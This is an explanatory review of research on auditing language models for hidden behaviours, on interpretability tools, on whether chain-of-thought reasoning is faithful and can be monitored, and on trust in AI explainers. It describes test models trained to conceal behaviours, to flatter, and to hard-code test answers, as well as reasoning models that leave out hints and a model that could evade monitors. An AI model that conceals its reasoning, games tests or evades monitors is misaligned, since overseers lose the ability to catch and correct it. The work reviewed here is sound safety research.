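The most successful tools only query the model. Text completion gives it plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. User sampling makes it write the next user message. Prefilling forces it to begin its answer with certain words. In the "scaffolded" versions of these tools, a second language model writes many varied prompts, and the agent receives all the results. The researchers also gave the agent 50 conversations from Petri, a separate auditing agent that looks for concerning behaviour.

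| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The gains came mainly from models trained on documents. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 87% and 83% of runs on the two groups of these models. Its overall average was 58%, which implies an average of about 31% on models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about itself is likely to produce similar documents when it continues plain text, so this tool probably works partly by recovering the training data.

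Five tools used the model's internals: SAEs, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. With the milder training against confession, they raised the success rate on average from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents, but left it at about 34% for models trained on conversations. With the stricter training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points for models trained on documents and 3.8 for models trained on conversations. This last group was the most difficult, and no tool of any kind raised its success rate by more than 2.1 points.

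Some results differed greatly from the averages. Praise reserved for Anthropic researchers was almost impossible to find through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that use the model's internals helped. But when the agent had the model write user messages, many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when the model had received the milder training against confession.

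### Why accurate evidence did not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by telling a language model the hidden behaviour and having it judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify that behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's investigations, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

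In many cases the agent hardly used the tool. In two thirds of runs with the unscaffolded version of text completion, it never called the tool at all. It also often used prefilling to make the model begin with words the model would probably have chosen anyway. This helps explain why scaffolding made such a difference, since the second model does the repetitive work of writing unusual prompts.

Some tools also gave misleading evidence. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated these. When given conversations from Petri, the agent questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of those runs, it then investigated ideas from Petri such as self-preservation, which has little to do with most of the hidden behaviours.

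Even good evidence requires interpretation. One model had learned to cheat at impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never looked for this kind of cheating. A judge who already knows the answer can easily see that the features are relevant, but it is much harder for an investigator to infer the cheating from them.

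The SAE was more helpful with a model that was sceptical of laws on AI. It showed features for AI governance and regulation, and the agent followed up with questions about policy. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. Activation oracles did better, with 14 successes, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion reached 15 without access to the model's internals.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) gives another reason for caution about scores from planted behaviours. An agent audited 163 test models with biased clinical reasoning, and the researchers measured how readily each model put its bias into words. When the agent used only conversation, its success correlated with this measure at 0.79. A high success rate may therefore reflect how readily the test models reveal their biases as much as the investigator's skill.

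### Finding the cause without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model that exploited reward-model errors and gave agents an NLA to investigate it. The agents identified the root cause without access to the training data. Other tools had not reliably made this possible.

In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and applied the NLA to the response. The agent found explanations that linked the behaviour to known errors in reward models. Some of these explanations named the invented University of Oxford study from which the model had learned about the errors. An NLA raised agents' success rate even when they also had all the training data.

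SAEs did not help reliably in either case. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for reward-model errors in general. In Anthropic's earlier work with agents, an SAE helped only when its training data included the made-up documents. This time, the researchers trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text that did not include those documents.

The NLA still has one advantage in this comparison, because its verbaliser starts as a copy of the test model and so has whatever that model learned about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the NLA brought out this hidden knowledge. If so, the verbaliser might add the connection to reward models itself when the activation contains only something about chocolate. That would still help an auditor find the cause, but it would be weaker evidence of what the test model was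 computing at that token.

The explanations from an NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but not reward models, so an auditor who chose that layer would have missed the cause. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, they found the Oxford study almost at once, and the NLA did not help.

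These success rates are not comparable with the 13% from July 2025, because the researchers changed both the agent and the grading. The new agent was based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. The earlier grader had given too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a rule to credit it and adjusted the grader until it agreed with two researchers on 22 reports. The rule makes sense for this test, but an NLA provides this kind of evidence, so comparing the two results could overstate the progress.

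### Explaining behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary models instead. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), explains a behaviour by changing the prompt and observing whether the behaviour changes. It works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
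2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes-or-no question that a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, will use to detect the behaviour in every later test.
3. **Investigate.** An agent tries 10 to 15 changes to the prompt. For each one, the target answers another 30 times, and the agent compares how often the behaviour occurs.
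4. **Verify.** A language model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only investigations with high scores.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first value, rounds down, and adds the second value. With 10 and 2 it therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually described the range as ending at or near the first value. The agent tested several possible reasons:

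| Version of the prompt | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Original code | 87% |
| The function alone, without the surrounding code | 93% |
| With a comment explaining what the two values do | 73% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| With a request to look for bugs | 43% |
| Only "max" changed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" changed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% |

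The two names together led Gemma to predict a range between a minimum and a maximum, even though it had usually done the arithmetic correctly. The error was just as common without the surrounding code, so the code was not the cause.

An investigation costs about $2. Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured results of the experiments, which remain valid even if the agent misinterprets them. They do not treat the agent's written explanation as the right answer, because it may be incomplete or partly wrong.

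### No gain from reading activations

The researchers used these experiments to make a test for interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 received a conversation and a claim that a certain change to the prompt would alter the behaviour, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the change had moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change had moved it by at most 15. The false claims were plausible because the investigating agent had chosen to test them.

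In some versions, Opus could also make up to five requests to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want these tools to fail. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma, where guessing would score 0.5, along with results for two other predictors.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
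|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also did not help with a second target, Qwen3-8B. The researchers varied the number of requests and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool, but neither change helped.

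The predictors did use the tools. For example, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that explicitly asking for natural-language replies would change Gemma's recommendation. The NLA's explanations didn't mention the difference between models that can write text and models that can't, so Opus concluded that the request would have no effect and correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

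In another case, Gemma chose the channel "xqc" for a request about the streaming site Twitch. It had copied the name from the settings of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's explanations described famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the setting would not affect Gemma's choice.

The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. A language model checked the NLA's explanations for 479 true claims and found only three cases where an explanation stated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Weaker hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to a prediction based on the conversation alone raised the AUROC by only 0.001, because nearly everything useful in them was already visible in the conversation.

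The test excludes methods that change activations, such as patching and steering, because they come close to running the experiment whose result Opus has to predict. It therefore does not measure how well these methods identify causes. Barez and colleagues consider it an open challenge to develop internal tools that clearly help agents.

### Training on the results

CHIVE also produced tens of thousands of training examples. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, on conversations each had taken part in. Each model had to predict whether a given change to the prompt would have altered its behaviour.

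They then tried a kind of question that the training had not covered. A user described a dispute and added an opinion about who was to blame, and the model agreed with the user. The researchers asked the model whether it would have answered differently without the opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes. Afterwards it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of the cases where it had not. The larger model always said no before training. Afterwards it said yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, though it improved more on multiple-choice questions with hints.

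On new investigations from CHIVE, both models came close to the accuracy of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. This accuracy could still come from knowing their behaviour as an outside observer would. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did.

Models trained to write full explanations did less well. Their explanations helped weak models predict the results of experiments but misled strong ones, because they often included specific, confident claims that were false. It is easier to train a model to make yes-or-no predictions, but these are less useful to someone who does not yet know what to ask.

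### Do the results conflict?

Karvonen and colleagues argue that planted behaviours are easier than ordinary ones to investigate with tools that read activations. Narrow training leaves unusual concepts in a model's activations, so an investigator can look for any concept that does not appear in the conversation. This works well for a model trained to hide a secret word. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as the name "max". The investigator can already see the prompt, but needs to know which of its many details caused the behaviour.

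This explains much of the difference between the NLA audit and CHIVE. In the audit, the conversation showed the chocolate but not the model's knowledge of reward models, so the NLA could add information. However, these tools don't always help with planted behaviours. On AuditBench, the same kinds of tools helped mainly when the models were trained on documents and trained less heavily not to confess. Whether a tool helps seems to depend less on whether someone planted the behaviour than on whether training left a trace the tool can find.

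The studies disagree about whether these tools produce new ideas. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses and other methods to check them. Karvonen and colleagues took four case studies from that work, including the model that answered English prompts in Russian, and described each behaviour to older Claude models without giving the cause. In at least 60% of attempts, the Claude models' first three guesses included the cause the NLA had suggested.

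This weakens the claim that nobody would have found those causes without an NLA. But the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, and could have emphasised the right details without meaning to. An investigator would also still have to check the three guesses, and an NLA may help decide which to check first.

Developers face this problem when they publish system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards to describe what a model believed while it was misbehaving. Karvonen and colleagues discuss one claim of this kind, that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that belief, which is a claim about cause. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such claims as only suggestive unless an experiment confirms them, and separating what the tool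 revealed from what a reader could have learned from the transcript. Most case studies in system cards don't make that comparison.

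## Can a model explain its own behaviour?

People who use a chatbot can rarely inspect its activations or run experiments on it, so they ask it for its reasons. A model can explain itself by writing out its reasoning before it answers, by giving reasons afterwards when asked, or by reporting an internal state, such as a concept it is representing at that moment. Reasoning written before the answer can affect it. Reasons given afterwards are faithful only if the model can recover what it computed earlier.

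### How Claude says it adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Anthropic's attribution graph for this sum shows a different method, with two paths that operate at the same time:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for sums near 92.
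- The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates features for a sum ending in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The last-digit feature also helps Haiku predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. Replacing it with a feature for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, so the feature affects the last digit.

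Anthropic suggests that Haiku learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such a guide. Nothing in this process makes its explanations match its calculations. Haiku's explanation is plausible because it describes how most people would add the numbers, but it isn't faithful to how Haiku added them.

### Working backwards from an answer

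A chain of thought has a better chance of being faithful, because the model can read its own reasoning when it writes the answer. But the model can make up the steps. Anthropic's researchers gave Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily calculate. In one version, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

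In another version, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku had to find the cosine and then multiply it by 5. According to the graph, it worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5, and then presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to match. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, Haiku calculated the root correctly whatever answer the user suggested.

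The two chains of thought look equally reasonable, so the researchers needed an attribution graph, or at least a second run with a different suggestion, to tell them apart.

### The hint test

The second of these methods is much cheaper, and researchers have turned it into a standard test:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. Researchers add a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, and ask again.
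3. If the model switches to that answer, they count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts the history of the test. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues influenced models with cues such as an expert's suggested answer, or example questions whose correct answers followed a pattern of position. The models' explanations did not mention the cues. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write long chains of thought. In 2025, Anthropic studied two such models and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hints tended to be longer than those that acknowledged them, so a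 lack of space was not the reason for the omissions.

Anthropic also found that further reinforcement learning raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training led a model to exploit a hint for reward, the model mentioned this in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. Training that rewards only the final answer does not directly reward a model for acknowledging how it reached that answer.

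Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the answers it influenced. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. The table shows the results for five kinds of hint, measured in two ways.

| What the hint said | Answers influenced | Acknowledged, by one judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and a panel |
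|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

One method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for keywords such as "professor said", and sent the text to a panel of three language models only if it found none. The two methods disagree most on hints that cite a professor. A model might write that a professor favours B and then argue for B on other grounds. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgment, but Claude Sonnet 4 may not. Young did not check either method against human readers.

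These choices make it hard to compare studies. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria differed, and the model may have changed since the earlier study, so the higher rate is not evidence that reasoning models have become more faithful.

Some of the answers counted as influenced may also have changed by chance. With the hint about the model's own earlier answer, 650 of 5,976 answers changed, or about 11%. Young ran each version of a question only once, with settings that reduce random variation, but any added text can change an answer when two options are nearly tied. If 3% of answers would have moved to the hinted option anyway, that would account for more than a quarter of the 650, and a model that did not mention the hint in those cases would have left nothing out.

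Models may be less likely to acknowledge a hint when it leads to the right answer. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A faithfulness rate based only on misleading hints could therefore greatly overstate how faithful a model is in ordinary use, where most of the information in a prompt is meant to help.

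Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions on standard benchmarks instead. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, giving a different argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that something other than the arguments produced the answers. Reasoning models did better than others on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

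### What the user gets to read

Many products show users the final answer but little or none of the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, therefore searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. Of 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted answer, 55.4% had such words only in the reasoning, 32.4% in both places, 11.8% in neither, and 0.5% only in the final answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in its reasoning 93% of the time, but in none of its 819 final answers.

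The prompt told the models to select one answer, so a reply that gives only an answer is not evidence that the model was hiding its reasons. The reasoning is also much longer than the final answer, so words on the list such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent" are more likely to appear in it by chance. Young suggests that the gap is a by-product of training, not intentional deception. Whatever the cause, a user who reads only the final answer will usually not learn that a hint affected it.

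### Why unfaithful reasoning may still be worth monitoring

A model's reasoning may reveal enough for a developer to catch dangerous behaviour, even if it does not fully explain how the model reached its decision. Researchers call this property monitorability and distinguish it from faithfulness. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, argued that reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful.

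The argument depends on how difficult the task is. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so the hint test is an unusually hard case for a monitor. But a standard transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it produces the next token. If a calculation or plan needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Some of any harmful plan that complex therefore has to appear in the text.

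This gives developers a reason to monitor a model's written reasoning, but only for tasks the model can't do without writing it out, and those tasks change as models improve. The reasoning must also stay readable. Korbak and colleagues (2025), including several OpenAI researchers, called monitoring a "fragile" opportunity. They warned, in Young's summary, that training that rewards only the final answer can cause reasoning to drift away from language people can follow. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in roughly this way, and the model's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read.

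Young also describes work by Boppana and colleagues (2026), who used probes to read a model's activations as it wrote its chain of thought. They found that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that plays no part in the decision.

### OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra

When GPT-6 Astra's release began in September 2026, OpenAI's own tests showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", Gizmodo reported. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra was significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

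In its safety overview, OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to do so, so it doesn't establish that the model tends to evade monitoring without being told. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This inference agrees with the 2025 argument, but a test can only find the kinds of hidden reasoning that its designers know to look for.

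Astra also reportedly uses a looped transformer, a design that passes activations through the same layers more than once. The model can therefore take more steps before it writes anything, so there is less reason to expect difficult reasoning to appear in the text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

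### Can a model detect a concept planted in its activations?

A report about an internal state is difficult to check because nobody knows the right answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by putting a known concept into a model's activations and then asking about it. He first published the work at Anthropic in 2025. To find the direction for volcanoes, for example, researchers can record an activation when someone asks the model about volcanoes and subtract the average activation for many other concepts:

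v = activation for "volcanoes" − average activation for other concepts

They then tell the model that they may have injected a thought, steer it with this direction and ask whether it notices anything.

Steering a model this way makes it more likely to write "volcano" whether or not it has noticed anything. The informative part of a reply is therefore the claim to have detected a thought. The model makes this claim before it names the concept, and should not make it when the researchers inject nothing.

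Lindsey found that models could sometimes notice an injected concept and name it correctly. Knowledge Atlas, a website with notes on the paper, gives a success rate of about 20% for Claude Opus 4.1 when the concept was injected at the best layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a later study by Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered in its trained role as an assistant. The researchers conclude that this behaviour comes mostly from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

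Naming the concept is harder. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on large models with public weights. The models could tell that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably say what. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and these came earlier in the reply than right guesses. One interpretation is that a model detects a disturbance and then confabulates its content.

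Other results suggest that some information about the content does get through. In an experiment with nine concepts, researchers gave the model an accurate description of how such introspection might work. Its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.2%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The information that its guesses carried about the injected concept rose from 0.62 to 1.05 bits. If all nine concepts are equally common, perfect guesses would carry:

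log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits

So the guesses were far better than chance but contained only about a third of the possible information. This is compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting a disturbance and identifying it are separate abilities, and that the second is much weaker. An explanation requires the ability to identify the disturbance.

Training can improve a model's ability to report its internal states. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that learned to report concepts injected into its activations, including some not used in training. But the model may only have learned to decode unusual activations, as an activation oracle does. An injection is also a large, artificial disturbance, so detecting one does not show that a model can report the ordinary states behind its answers.

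### Which representations can a model put into words?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) investigates why a model can report some of its representations but not others. It introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool that finds the directions in activation space that make a model more likely to output a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

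To build the lens, the researchers measure how a small change to an activation h in a middle layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, J, for each layer. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the lens then gives every word in the vocabulary a score:

scores = W·J·h

where W is the step that normally turns the final layer into word scores. The averaging matters because it separates what an activation generally disposes the model to say from what it does in one particular text. A high score for "spider" means that the model is in a position to mention spiders, even if it never does.

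For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" had a high score just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

This result alone is unsurprising, since the researchers chose these directions for their effect on words. In a stronger test, they took a full representation of a concept, obtained without the lens, and split it into the part that a few J-lens directions can express and the part left over. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remaining part at the same strength. When they also stopped the remaining part from changing the J-lens directions in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

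The model also reasons with these representations. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to identify the spider without naming it. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

Other tasks do not depend on these representations. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-lens directions. When they asked it to name the language, it said French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. To do so, it evidently used information about the language that the swap did not affect.

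In a similar experiment, the model continued a text whose lines had a fixed width. It broke the lines in roughly the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65 but did not move the line break. These experiments used only eight and eleven passages, but the results were consistent.

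This may explain the addition case. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. A model might therefore be able to report its intermediate results but not have access to how it performed each addition. If asked how it added the numbers, it would have to rely on what it has read about arithmetic. The two studies used different models and methods, so this remains a hypothesis.

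In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so the absence of a word is weak evidence that the model can't report the concept. A concept's presence doesn't guarantee a truthful report either. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens just as often when the model was continuing the passage, but there it had no effect on the output, so a model that gave it as the reason for its choice of words would be wrong.

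### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

A model may explain its own behaviour correctly without introspection, by guessing the way an outside observer would. Researchers can test for privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that others lack, by giving another model the same task.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using records of that behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, and it continued to predict accurately after the researchers changed its behaviour with further training. The researchers found this advantage on simple tasks but could not produce it on more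 complex ones.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked about a model's internals instead. They trained models to describe what features represent, what changing an activation would do, and which parts of a prompt affected an answer. They used existing interpretability methods to get the correct answers. A model generally explained itself better than a different model did, even when the other model was more capable.

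That advantage may come more from a shared format than from self-knowledge. A model already has the layers to process its own activations, whereas another model must first learn to interpret them. This would make a copy of the target a good explainer, as in activation oracles and NLAs, but it would not show that the target has access to the causes of its behaviour. The training answers also carry over any faults in the methods that produced them.

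In Karvonen and colleagues' work with CHIVE, by contrast, Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict the effects of prompt edits on Qwen3-8B as well as Qwen itself did. Binder and colleagues' models had to predict a simple property of an answer, which a model might do by internally working out part of that answer. CHIVE's task requires a model to compare two prompts and identify which details of each affect its behaviour. This task is closer to what users mean when they ask a model why it did something, and on present evidence a model has no clear advantage at it over another model trained on the same records.

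## When can an opaque explainer be trusted?

If a model has little advantage in explaining itself, an outside explainer may work just as well. But that explainer is usually a language model too, and nobody knows exactly why it writes what it writes.

### The regress argument

Suppose an auditor uses an AI explainer to find out why a bank's model refused a loan, and the explanation is that the model relied on the applicant's address. She can't check this by reading the bank's model or the explainer, because both are opaque. She could use a second AI to explain the first explainer, but it would be just as opaque, so she would need a reason to trust it too. The same is true of any further explainer she adds.

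*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) states that, for explanations in general, people must either trust an explanation blindly or support it with further explanations, which raise the same problem. *Trust in AI* (2022) calls this a second trust problem, in addition to whether to trust the model. It also cites a study in which people trusted a transparent model more than an opaque one, even though the transparent model performed worse. So an explanation can increase trust without giving people a good reason for it.

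The blog post *interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* applies the argument to natural language autoencoders (NLAs). An NLA is itself made of language models, so it is as hard to read as its target. The post proposes that trust in a tool should fall as its complexity rises, but acknowledges that validation matters more. People trust AlphaFold, a complicated AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, because scientists have checked its predictions against known answers. The most serious questions about a language model have no known answers to check against.

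### Testing the claim instead of the explainer

The auditor can test the explainer's claim by changing the address on the application and running the bank's model again. The result will be the same whether the claim came from an expert, a language model or a lucky guess, so she doesn't need to trust the explainer.

One reader of the blog post describes using a very simple method, looking directly at the weights of a small transformer, and concluding that it had learned the rules for pairing quotation marks and brackets. A few test sentences suggested that it had learned neither. The reader argues that whether someone can test a claim depends on the claim, not on how complicated the tool was.

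Checking an explanation is much easier than finding one when there are many possible causes and each takes little effort to test. For example, an agent needed a series of experiments to trace Gemma's mistake about the random-number function to the names "max" and "min", but anyone can now check this by renaming the two values and counting the wrong answers. Similarly, once researchers suspected that faulty training data made Claude reply in Russian, they only had to search for that data.

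Two kinds of claim are much harder to check:

- **Claims that something is absent.** A single example can refute the claim that a model never deceives its users, but no number of honest answers can prove it. Looking for the example may be as hard as explaining the model.
- **Claims about beliefs and intentions.** No single experiment can settle whether a model "thinks" it is being tested. Researchers can only check whether the explanations change as expected when they make a test more realistic.

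These claims often matter most for safety. The reader who tested the small transformer also accepts that questions such as whether a model is scheming may not yield testable predictions.

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues that some trust may always be necessary. It models explanation as a search through a network of knowledge, and finds that the search can fail even if both sides communicate perfectly and want the same thing. More knowledgeable explainers may find it harder to explain their insights. But the auditor can still test the claim about the address without understanding how the explainer reached it.

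### When the explainer and the judge make the same mistakes

Researchers often use a language model to check explanations. Heap and colleagues, for example, had the same model write and judge descriptions of features. Using a different model as the judge helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, called CAPA:

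κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For multiple-choice questions, observed agreement is the probability that both models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what one would expect from two models that are equally accurate but make their mistakes independently. If the models give the right option average probabilities of a and b, and each question has n options, then:

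chance agreement = a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (n − 1)

Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time on questions with four options. By chance, they would both be right on 0.49 of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.03, for a chance agreement of 0.52. If they agree on 76% of questions, κ is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. κ counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, which some older measures don't.

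The researchers then had nine language models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The judges marked the free-form answers without seeing the correct ones. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, however, Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

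The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because better models earn higher marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models of different abilities, matching each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. A judge from another company may therefore be less independent than it seems, and the problem may grow as models improve.

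These results are correlations, since nobody has found a way to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities. The judges all date from 2024 and marked answers to exam questions, not explanations of networks. Shared errors could be a bigger problem for explanations, which often have no answer key. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 was wrong, but a judge trained on similar arithmetic textbooks might well accept it.

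Suppose 20% of an explainer's explanations are wrong. If the judge misses one in ten of the wrong explanations, 2% of all explanations are wrong but approved. If shared assumptions make it miss six in ten, 12% are. Researchers could not tell from the judge's scores alone which case they were in.

### When training rewards explanations that look good

Using the judge's scores to train the explainer makes these errors more likely. Suppose the judge slightly prefers confident, detailed explanations. The explainer writes a cautious explanation that is correct and scores 0.6, and a detailed one that is wrong and scores 0.7. Training makes explanations like the second more common. After thousands of such comparisons, the average score has risen, but the explanations may have become less accurate. This can happen without any intention to deceive, and human judges with the same preference would cause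 the same problem.

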